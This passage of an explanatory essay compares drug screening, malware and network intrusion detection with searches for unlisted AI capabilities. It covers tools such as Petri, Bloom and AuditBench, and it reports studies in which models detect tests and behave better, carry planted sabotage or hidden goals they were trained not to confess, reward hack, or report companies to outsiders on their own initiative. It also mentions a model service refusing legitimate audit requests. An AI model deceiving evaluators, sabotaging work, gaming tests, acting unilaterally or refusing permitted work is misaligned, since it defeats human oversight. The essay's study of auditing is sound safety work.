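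The best test of the passport's accuracy is probably a randomised trial by Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), reported in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*. They gave 48 trained cyclists, who were not subject to doping rules, weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. Two specialists who did not know which cyclists had received EPO independently examined the blood records of the 47 who completed the series. Each correctly suspected 21 of the 23 cyclists who had taken EPO, a sensitivity of 91.3%. One specialist raised no false alarms among the 24 on placebo, and the other raised one.

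The urine tests in the same trial detected 63.8% and 58.6% of samples from cyclists on EPO. Comparing these figures directly with the passport's overstates the passport's advantage, because they are percentages of samples and the passport's is a percentage of people. Each cyclist gave up to seven urine samples, and a tester needs only one positive. Even so, the urine tests depended heavily on timing, much more than the passport did.

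The accuracy figures are also imprecise because the trial had only 47 people. There were no false alarms among 24 cyclists, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%. The researchers knew when the cyclists had received EPO and took blood at regular intervals, which sports authorities cannot do. They also had to imitate the official software in a spreadsheet. Heuberger's team mentions two other EPO studies, one in which every participant had at least one abnormal or suspicious reading and one in which nobody did. Neither study had experts read the full records, so they don't contradict the trial, but they suggest that the result depends a great deal on the dose and on how the researchers define an alarm.

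The passport can reveal doping without identifying the drug, but only if the drug changes one of the passport's markers and the earlier readings really were normal for that athlete. An AI developer who compared a new model with the previous one would have trouble using the same kind of baseline. A new model is supposed to be different, so a change would not by itself call for an explanation, as a sudden change in an athlete's blood does.

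### Why most alarms can be false

A test that correctly clears 99% of harmless samples can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory tests 100,000 samples, of which 100 contain an unlisted hazard. With a sensitivity of 90%, the test flags 90 of those. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless samples, which is 999. Only about 8% of the 1,089 alarms are real.

Better sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the test found all 100 hazards, only about 9% of the alarms would be real. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 47%. For a rare hazard, most of the benefit comes from reducing false alarms, which is difficult for a test designed to react to things nobody has seen before.

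Like the tests of Android malware classifiers, validation studies can hide this problem, because they usually contain far more positive samples than a laboratory would see if it screened everyone. The table below shows the share of alarms that were real in each study and the share that would be real if only one sample in 1,000 contained the hazard.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alarms in the study | Real alarms at 1 in 1,000 |
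|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabinoid receptor test, read by experts | 94.6% | 98.5% | 92% | 6% |
| Cannabinoid receptor test, read by computer | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74% | 2% |
| Opioid receptor test | 85% | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Passport, specialist with one false alarm | 91.3% | 95.8% | 95% | 2% |

A rate of one in 1,000 is too low for some of these uses. About 15% of the emergency patients in the larger cannabinoid study had taken one of the drugs, and even the lower survey estimates suggest that doping is much more common than one athlete in 1,000. If 10% of athletes dope, about 71% of the second specialist's alarms would be real. A hospital can also raise the rate by testing only patients whose symptoms make a new drug plausible.

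A test can still be useful when few of its alarms are real. In the worked example, the laboratory would have to check 1,000 samples at random to find one hazard, but only about 12 flagged ones. Running the 1,089 flagged samples through a mass spectrometer also costs much less than running all 100,000. False alarms are a bigger problem when each alarm takes a long time to check. If each of the 1,089 alarms needed as much checking as Anthropic's attack on weakened AES, the work would take roughly 180 person-years.

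### Watching programs and networks

Antivirus products have long tested for effects. If a scan finds nothing wrong with a file, the product can let it run and watch for harmful actions. In its Malware Protection Test, AV-Comparatives runs every sample that the scans missed and counts a failure if the product neither prevents nor reverses the malware's changes. In the March 2026 test, the products stopped more than 90% of these samples. However, the samples were weeks old, and products did worse against new malware in the 2014 frozen-scanner test.

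This method requires a company to know which actions are harmful. It would work badly against Fast16, which made engineering calculations slightly wrong, because running calculations is not suspicious.

Anomaly detection is meant to work without a description of the harm. A program learns what normal activity on a network looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it, so in principle it can detect an attack that nobody has described. Researchers had studied the idea for many years when *Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) asked why people defending real networks hardly used it and still relied mostly on signatures.

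Part of their answer was that errors have serious consequences. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate produces more alarms than analysts can investigate, as in the worked example.

Sommer and Paxson also argued that detecting attacks by looking for anomalies doesn't suit machine learning. A learning program is good at recognising more of what it has seen, so it can separate spam from ordinary mail if it has plenty of examples of both. An anomaly detector has to recognise attacks from examples of normal traffic alone. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and much of what is unusual is harmless. An analyst who learns only that something is unusual still has to work out whether it matters. Finally, they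 thought researchers lacked realistic public data on which to test their systems, so good published results were little evidence of performance on a real network.

Sixteen years later, most of these problems remain. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) states that a typical company's security centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 70 people working full time. Researchers have built tools that rank alerts by how unusual they are, but these tend to do poorly when an attack resembles ordinary activity. *Cutting the Fuse* also finds that anomaly detectors still don't explain their alarms well enough for analysts to know what to do next.

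Yang, Iyer and Wang worked with a real security centre that had logged 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 80,000 a day. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks in that period. An individual alert is therefore weak evidence that someone has broken in, although more than 11 of the alerts may have been correct, because one attack can set off many alerts and a correct alert may concern an attack that failed. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied security analysts' own view of the problem in *99% False Positives*.

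Researchers also still complain about unrealistic testing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that published detectors consistently score very well and sets out to retest them under stricter conditions, partly because information can leak from the training data into the test data. TESSERACT exposed the same problem in malware classifiers.

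A small experiment from September 2026 suggests how large the difference can be. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) compared a rule-based tool with a detector trained on a public collection of network traffic. On new traffic from the researchers' own laboratory, which included 105 attacks, the rule-based tool detected 61 and raised 97 false alarms. The trained detector raised no false alarms but found only one attack. The researchers think their traffic may have differed from the training data in ordinary ways, such as packet size and connection rate. The detector was trained on attacks as well as normal traffic, so the result isn't a pure test of anomaly detection, and another detector might have done better. But an anomaly detector depends even more on an accurate picture of normal traffic.

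The researchers also tried raising an alarm only when both tools agreed. This eliminated the false alarms but kept at most one of the 61 attacks the rules had found. Drug laboratories can require agreement between two tests because mass spectrometry can usually identify whatever triggered the first. A second detector that misses 99% of attacks can't show whether the first was right, so an analyst still has to check the first detector's alarms.

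## Experiments in searching AI models for unlisted capabilities

A toxicologist can record everything measurable in a blood sample and search the recording later, but an AI model's abilities show only when someone gives it tasks that need them. Searching for unlisted abilities therefore requires tasks that nobody has listed, and since 2025 several research groups have used other models to write them.

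### Automated Capability Discovery

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject", though the same model can fill both roles. The search starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and runs for thousands of rounds.

In each round, the scientist is given a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks. It writes the family as a short program containing the instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance. Then it compares the family with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. The program scores tasks that have one correct answer, and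 GPT-4o judges the responses to the others. Tasks that the subject consistently solves enter the archive as capabilities, and those it consistently fails enter as failures. At the end, software groups similar tasks and the scientist writes a report on the groups.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

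Each search ran for 5,000 rounds. The totals include tasks the subject failed, so they are not counts of capabilities. The tasks from the first search fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, legal questions and creative writing.

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks from that first search, and the raters considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with the raters' judgements of the answers (F1 score of 0.86), but were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. That is a serious weakness in a search for new abilities, since an ability that surprises experts will probably appear on tasks that are hard to mark.

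Even one of the successes the paper highlights looks doubtful. The task describes a solid object from three sides. Read literally, the front view shows a four-unit-high square topped by a three-unit-high triangle, for a total height of seven units, but the side view gives a total height of five. GPT-4o described a pyramid without mentioning the discrepancy, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

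None of the discoveries that Lu and colleagues discuss in detail is dangerous. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Lu and colleagues suggest that the method could reveal a new way around a model's safeguards.

The search was also broad and shallow. Each task cost about ten cents and consisted of a single written question and answer. Some tasks involved cryptography, but one of them only asked GPT-4o to replace letters with the names of colours, and the model got it wrong. Anthropic spent about $100,000 to find the weakness in HAWK, which would pay for about a million of these tasks. A search like this could suggest that cryptography deserves a closer look, but it would be very unlikely to find a new attack.

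After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of the scientist model's proposals still counted as new. Lu and colleagues infer that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities, though a lenient novelty filter could also explain this. Other researchers have since built on the method in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which also has a scientist model propose tasks that might reveal surprising abilities or failures.

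### Petri and Bloom

Most of the other open-ended tools look for tendencies. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates any tools the target model needs. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach. A third model scores each conversation for deception, sycophancy and other qualities, and the researcher reads those with the most worrying scores.

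Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some conversations, the model being tested found evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic already knew about this behaviour from earlier tests of Claude 4, but Petri made it easy to vary the circumstances. Models reported less when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

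Petri places few limits on what the target model might do, but someone still has to choose the situations in which to test it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the standard set to 181 seed instructions, adding situations such as several models colluding.

The new version also addressed the problem that models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising the test by a median of 47.3%. They targeted cases where a model says in its reasoning that it is being tested, so Anthropic doesn't know how much they reduced unspoken recognition. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions of their own accord, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less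 obvious and the models overlooked them. A lower score in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and released an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used Petri to build its own realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

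*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a behaviour somebody has already named, generates many situations that might provoke it, and measures how often it occurs. The tool therefore can't find an unlisted behaviour, but it can quickly turn a newly discovered one into a test. Gupta's team built tests for four behaviours in a few days.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

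Researchers can measure how much these tools miss by training a behaviour into a model and checking whether the search finds it, much as toxicologists test a drug screen by adding a known drug to clean urine. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once and an investigator agent that studies a single model in depth. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones.

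| Search | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 10 planted behaviours | 7 found |
| Anthropic's investigator, one run | One hidden goal | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic's investigator, many runs pooled | The same goal | 42% of attempts |
| AuditBench agent, ordinary chat | 14 behaviours in 56 models | 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench agent with Petri's results | The same models | 30.9% of runs |
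| AuditBench agent with its best tool | The same models | 58.0% of runs |
| Automated audit alone | 3 saboteurs | 1 identified |
| Automated audit with a human reader | 3 saboteurs | 3 identified |

The AuditBench figures reflect lenient scoring, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent's best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The tool worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from examples.

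Adding Petri's results lowered the AuditBench agent's overall success rate and changed which behaviours it found. The agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. For a planted concern with animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits to its standard seed instructions, which at the time dealt largely with opportunities for serious sabotage. An open-ended tool can therefore miss behaviours that its starting list of situations doesn't cover.

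The sabotage experiment most closely resembled a real pre-release audit. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from roughly 700 seed instructions. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the evidence for two of the three sabotaging models was missing from the overall report and the average scores. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and identified all five models correctly within two hours. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with the GPT-4o update, when it gave good overall results more weight than the unease of a few testers.

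This success is limited evidence about unlisted hazards. The auditor knew to look for sabotage, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms because it included only two harmless models. The auditor put the chance that each was a saboteur below 50% but saw some warning signs that a real audit would have had to follow up.

Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that models altered in this way follow instructions less well than the originals and sometimes recite their training data unprompted. These flaws could make them easier to catch, but general misbehaviour can also hide planted behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues found that even their harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. They say the automated audit would have succeeded on its own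 if it had compared the saboteurs with a released model.

In all of these experiments, researchers planted tendencies or goals in models. None of the experiments measured how often a search found an unusual planted skill, so their success rates don't apply to hidden abilities.

### How the searching model affects the result

Automated Capability Discovery can test only the tasks that its scientist model proposes. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it proposed more than twice as many new tasks for the same subject. These covered most of the areas GPT-4o had explored and some it had not, such as inventing a language for creatures that navigate by echoes. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. This should help, but models from different companies may still overlook some of the same capabilities, just as separately developed virus scanners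 missed some of the same files.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed what they gave Petri's auditor and measured the effect. They studied reward hacking, here defined as using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10 when the auditor could read records of the target's performance on a related benchmark. A summary of the benchmark without any records produced most of the increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to work from lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

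The increase most likely occurred because the summary gave the auditor a description of the kind of cheating to provoke. If so, automated search is less effective for hazards that nobody has described yet. However, the effect disappeared when Slater's team framed reward hacking differently, and neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for sycophancy or for obeying harmful instructions.

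Safety restrictions on the auditor can also interfere with an audit. Slater's team had to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol's audits of harmful obedience from its analysis because the service flagged many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them. A developer can switch off such restrictions on its own models, but outside testers may not be able to, and refusals would then limit their search for dangerous behaviour.

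Bloom's results also depend on the choice of model. Gupta and colleagues planted ten quirks, and Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. But when GPT-5 ran the conversations instead of Claude Opus 4.1, Bloom barely detected one of the nine. Opus 4.1's grades correlated strongly with human grades (0.86), though on only 40 conversations. The three graders in Slater's experiment agreed with one another only moderately.

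### Whether AI tests have something like cross-reactivity

If abilities rise together, AI tests could have something like the cross-reactivity of an immunoassay. A developer could notice that a model had become much more capable in general and look for dangers that earlier tests had not covered.

Researchers first treated this overlap as a nuisance. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, showed that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can be hard to separate from general capability. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the earlier paper's title as a term for misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains. The overlap would be useful to someone trying to detect unlisted abilities, as cross-reactivity sometimes is in drug testing.

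How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability depends heavily on which score is used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark asks a model to pick out unsafe behaviour from records of other agents' work. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge. But the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models, so findings from a handful of models need caution.

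These benchmarks test safety, not dangerous capability. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, come closer to the question by studying 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, in chemistry and biology. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how firmly it kept to its restrictions, and how usable its output was when it complied with a harmful request. Hazardous knowledge rose over time within every company's family of models, as expected if it follows general progress. The three measures were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.33 to 0.56). A general score may therefore give some indication of what a model knows but little indication of how dangerous its answers are.

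Jin and colleagues use an AI grader only to compare models, because it ranked them in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. A developer with a fixed threshold would need to correct such a grader's scores before relying on them, since most commitments depend on the level a model reaches, not its rank.

### Predicting an unseen test

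There is more evidence about abilities in general. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores move together. When the analysis allowed for three such quantities, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Some of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything, and adjusting for release date lowered the figure by 14.9 percentage points.

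Zhu tested whether general ability predicts performance on an unseen test by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The four main targets were "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Three underlying quantities predicted these scores slightly better than one, but only with the simpler statistical methods, which also fitted best. A single general score therefore leaves out some information about specialised skills.

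Zhu points out that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, because when only one was hidden, the other three could help predict it. Hiding one is like testing an immunoassay or a virus scanner on a new member of a familiar family, where fixed tests do best. An ability with no close relative among the tests, such as cryptanalysis, would be more like a new family.

Other work also finds that general scores predict well on average, with exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one capability score to each model and finds it a good predictor overall, but notes that Claude models are commonly strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge, though it treats correlations from as few as five models as robust.

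Even when scores on two benchmarks are highly correlated, a model can do much better on one than on the other. If the correlation is 0.79 and the scores follow a bell curve, about one in twenty of the models that are exactly average on the first benchmark would be in the top sixth on the second. With hundreds of specialised skills, most models will probably have some that are far better than their general scores suggest.

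A correlation also doesn't show where the danger begins. A developer might know that cryptanalysis improves with general ability, but not at what general score a model can break a real algorithm until somebody has tried. The relationship is hardest to apply to the newest model, which is usually stronger than all the models researchers used to estimate it. Developers can use general scores to decide when to search harder, but not as a substitute for searching.

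### Watching how people use a released model

Users can supply tasks that neither a developer nor a scientist model would think of. Anthropic's Clio (2024) was an early tool for learning from users without reading everyone's conversations. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so analysts can see patterns they had not specified in advance.

Grouping conversations should work best for hazards that appear in many ordinary exchanges, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. A single expert who spends weeks getting a model to help develop a new attack would produce very few conversations, and the summaries might describe them as mathematics. Developers also can't see how people use models downloaded to their own computers.

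Some hazards appear before a model has outside users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were being tested at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal testing. A developer could analyse its own staff's use of an unreleased model in the same way, but a few thousand employees will try fewer things than hundreds of millions of customers.

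### Too little time, money and access

Limited time and model access make any open-ended search difficult for outside testers. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks previously. Several testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can complete a large evaluation. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month just to check the attack on weakened AES, so a tester with a few days could not have confirmed a result like that even after finding it.

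Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity benchmark based on serious flaws that nobody had published. His team would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a benchmark with twenty flaws would cost between $1 million and $2 million. The team would also have to compete with governments for the same information.

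Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, says the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Some evaluators want to start testing models during training, which would give them more time and might reveal problems before the company's own staff begin to rely on the model. Chan thinks earlier testing would help but would not solve what he considers the underlying problem, the difficulty of building a secure container for something much smarter than its builders.

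## What a clean result can prove, and where the comparison with drugs fails

Even with unlimited time and access, testers would have to decide how much a clean result proves. A model that passes every test may be harmless, or it may have a dangerous ability that the tests missed. No experiment can settle this for abilities that nobody has thought of, so testers must rely partly on theory. The oldest relevant theory comes from antivirus research.

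### Why no virus detector is perfect

In *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), the computer scientist Leonard Adleman recalls that a student named Fred Cohen came to him during a computer security class with an idea for a new kind of threat, the computer virus. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, went on to prove that no program can correctly identify every virus. By a virus he meant a program that infects other programs with a copy of itself. The proof runs as follows:

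1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, which examines any program and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Somebody else can then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects others, so it is one.
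5. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The proof shows only that every detector errs on at least one program. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could still be right nearly all the time, or could avoid one type of error altogether. A detector that called every program a virus would have no false negatives, but it would be useless. Cohen noted that every virus has some scheme that can detect it, and every scheme has some virus that can get past it. He suggested tolerating errors of both kinds to catch many viruses.

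Cohen thought that detectors which watch a program's behaviour could not be perfect either. Evans sees no theoretical reason why they couldn't be, provided somebody can define harmful behaviour precisely enough. Their views are closer than they seem, because Cohen's example also depends on that definition. He used a compiler, a program that translates code, which may copy itself for good reasons, so an observer would have to know which copying was harmful.

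Evans adds that similar proofs apply to almost any behaviour of a program. So no general procedure can decide, for every possible AI model, whether it will ever do something dangerous. This is a weak argument against evaluations, because a test that was wrong about one model in a billion would be consistent with the proof and good enough for any practical purpose. Evaluators need to know how often a clean result is wrong, and they can't get that rate from the proof.

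### How far a clean result should lower the odds

A rough rate takes three numbers. Let q be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. Let c be the coverage, here the chance that the tests cover that ability, and s the sensitivity, the chance that they detect an ability they cover. If there are no false positives, the chance that the model has the ability despite a clean result is

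q(1 − cs) / (1 − qcs).

If q = 0.2, c = 0.6 and s = 0.9, values chosen only for illustration, then 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. The tests cover it in 120 of these and detect it in 108, so 92 of the 892 models that pass still have one. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model has a dangerous ability from 20% to about 10%.

Perfect sensitivity would lower the share of dangerous models among those with clean results only a little further, to about 9%, because 80 dangerous models have abilities that no test covers. Raising coverage to 0.9, with sensitivity unchanged, would lower it to about 4.5%. The formula depends only on the product of coverage and sensitivity, so coverage matters more in this example only because it has more room to improve. A developer with broad but poorly run tests would gain more from better elicitation.

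Veterinary scientists make the same calculation when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, call this quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". They say the calculations usually assume no false positives because vets investigate each positive until they confirm or dismiss it. *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza* multiplies the share of poultry farms under surveillance by the sensitivity of the surveillance and by the chance of testing a farm soon enough. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, which covers a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, leaves out unsampled districts and describes its results as "only valid for the areas sampled".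 A developer could state a similar limit when reporting a clean evaluation.

Vets can count farms, but nobody has a full list of dangerous abilities, so any value of c for an AI model is a judgement. It may be low. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmarks with thirteen capabilities that matter under European AI rules, and found no questions on three and only a token number on another seven. If each of the thirteen were equally likely to be the dangerous one, and only the remaining three had adequate tests, c would be about 0.23. A clean result would then lower the chance from 20% to about 16.5%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a leading developer, which also runs its own tests.

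A large number of tests can also make coverage look broader than it is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked certain abilities. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same thing. They could not check whether the set covered "basic" situational awareness because DeepMind had never explicitly defined it.

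### How many clean trials are enough

Sensitivity is easier to measure than coverage, at least for failures that happen often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the statistical rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 520 harmless answers, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 174.

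Such a result is strong evidence against a failure that would occur once in 100 trials, since a model with that rate would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time. It is almost no evidence against a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 about 95% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 30,000 trials.

The amount of evidence a developer needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks two harm rates are equally likely, one half the other. The regulator would need 915 clean trials if the higher rate were 1 in 100, but about 92,000 if it were 1 in 10,000.

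Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a team's whole campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers on a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the team has to know that its campaign is that good, which requires testing it on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

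None of this improves coverage. Thirty thousand clean answers about biology are no evidence about cryptanalysis. Even within biology, they are weak evidence about real use unless the test questions resemble what users will ask. Kaur found that two popular safety benchmarks differed measurably from ordinary users' requests. The benchmarks may still resemble attackers' requests, for which Kaur had no data.

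### The assumptions a developer would have to defend

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a developer who cites evaluations as evidence of safety should publish the assumptions behind them, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
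- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real, more dangerous task.
- The evaluators have elicited the model's full relevant ability.

The list closely matches the calculation above. The first assumption is about coverage, and the last is about sensitivity. The assumption about proxies affects both, because a model might cause the harm by a route that does not require the tested skill.

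Developers who use today's tests to judge whether it is safe to train future models must make the further assumption that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear long enough before the dangerous ones for somebody to notice. They must also track everything that makes models more capable and forecast the effect accurately. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify assuming such a gap, since the same underlying improvement might produce both sorts of ability at once.

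They are more hopeful about ruling out misuse than harm from models that act on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators have to find whatever human attackers could find, which is difficult but gives them a standard. A model acting on its own might notice ways to cause harm that no person would.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so the rule would probably stop most work on leading models. A reader who rejects that conclusion can still accept the requirement to publish. If a developer had to give even a rough estimate of its coverage, with reasons, outsiders would learn something they can't learn from a list of passed tests.

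A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), goes further and argues that evaluations can show what a model can do but never the limit of what it can do. Its best example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on a published benchmark fell far below what the model could achieve. It exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in the benchmark, but when other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

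The example proves that elicitation can fail by a wide margin, but Kaur's figures suggest that a clean result can still be strong evidence when testers have measured how well their methods work on a suitable control. Barnett and Thiergart's argument about what they call unknown unknowns is stronger, because there is no result to interpret where no test exists.

### Testing a series of models

Developers test one model after another as abilities grow. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this process by placing all dangers on a single scale. At each level of danger the tests have a certain detection rate, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects something. If the rate is constant, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is

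e^(−rate × distance beyond the threshold).

In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. At a rate of 0.5, a model at level 10 has a chance of e^(−2.5), or about 8%, of having crossed the threshold unnoticed. If the evaluators have built few tests for dangers above level 6, so that the rate there is only 0.1, the exponent shrinks to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. If the threshold lies well above the level where tests become sparse, the chance exceeds 80%, even when the tests for lower levels are very good.

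Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their budget between tests just above the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who concentrate on the distant threshold won't see the trend towards it, but if they test only near the current level, they may be late to notice a sudden jump. Bova and colleagues also find that the longer a developer waits to build good tests, the more it has to spend in a shorter time.

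The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their model has no false positives. It also has only one scale, which matters more for unlisted abilities. A developer could have excellent tests of software exploitation at every level and still miss an AI model that was only moderately good at software but could break encryption. Their model is therefore most useful for a danger already on the list, where it supports replacing tests that have become too easy.

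Repeated clean results also need careful interpretation. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus*, about Australia, explains that negative findings from several periods can together give more certainty than those from any single period, but that older findings lose value because the virus may have arrived since. Certainty also builds slowly when each search is weak. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* found that surveillance in Nigeria improved between 2014 and 2016 but still had only a small chance of detecting very low levels of polio. One method relied on symptoms that most infected people never develop, and the other covered too few people.

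The gaps in fixed AI tests also persist from year to year. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of gaining a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover, and that later models keep it. After ten models have passed, the chance that the latest has such an ability is about 18%, and the ten clean results don't reduce it.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

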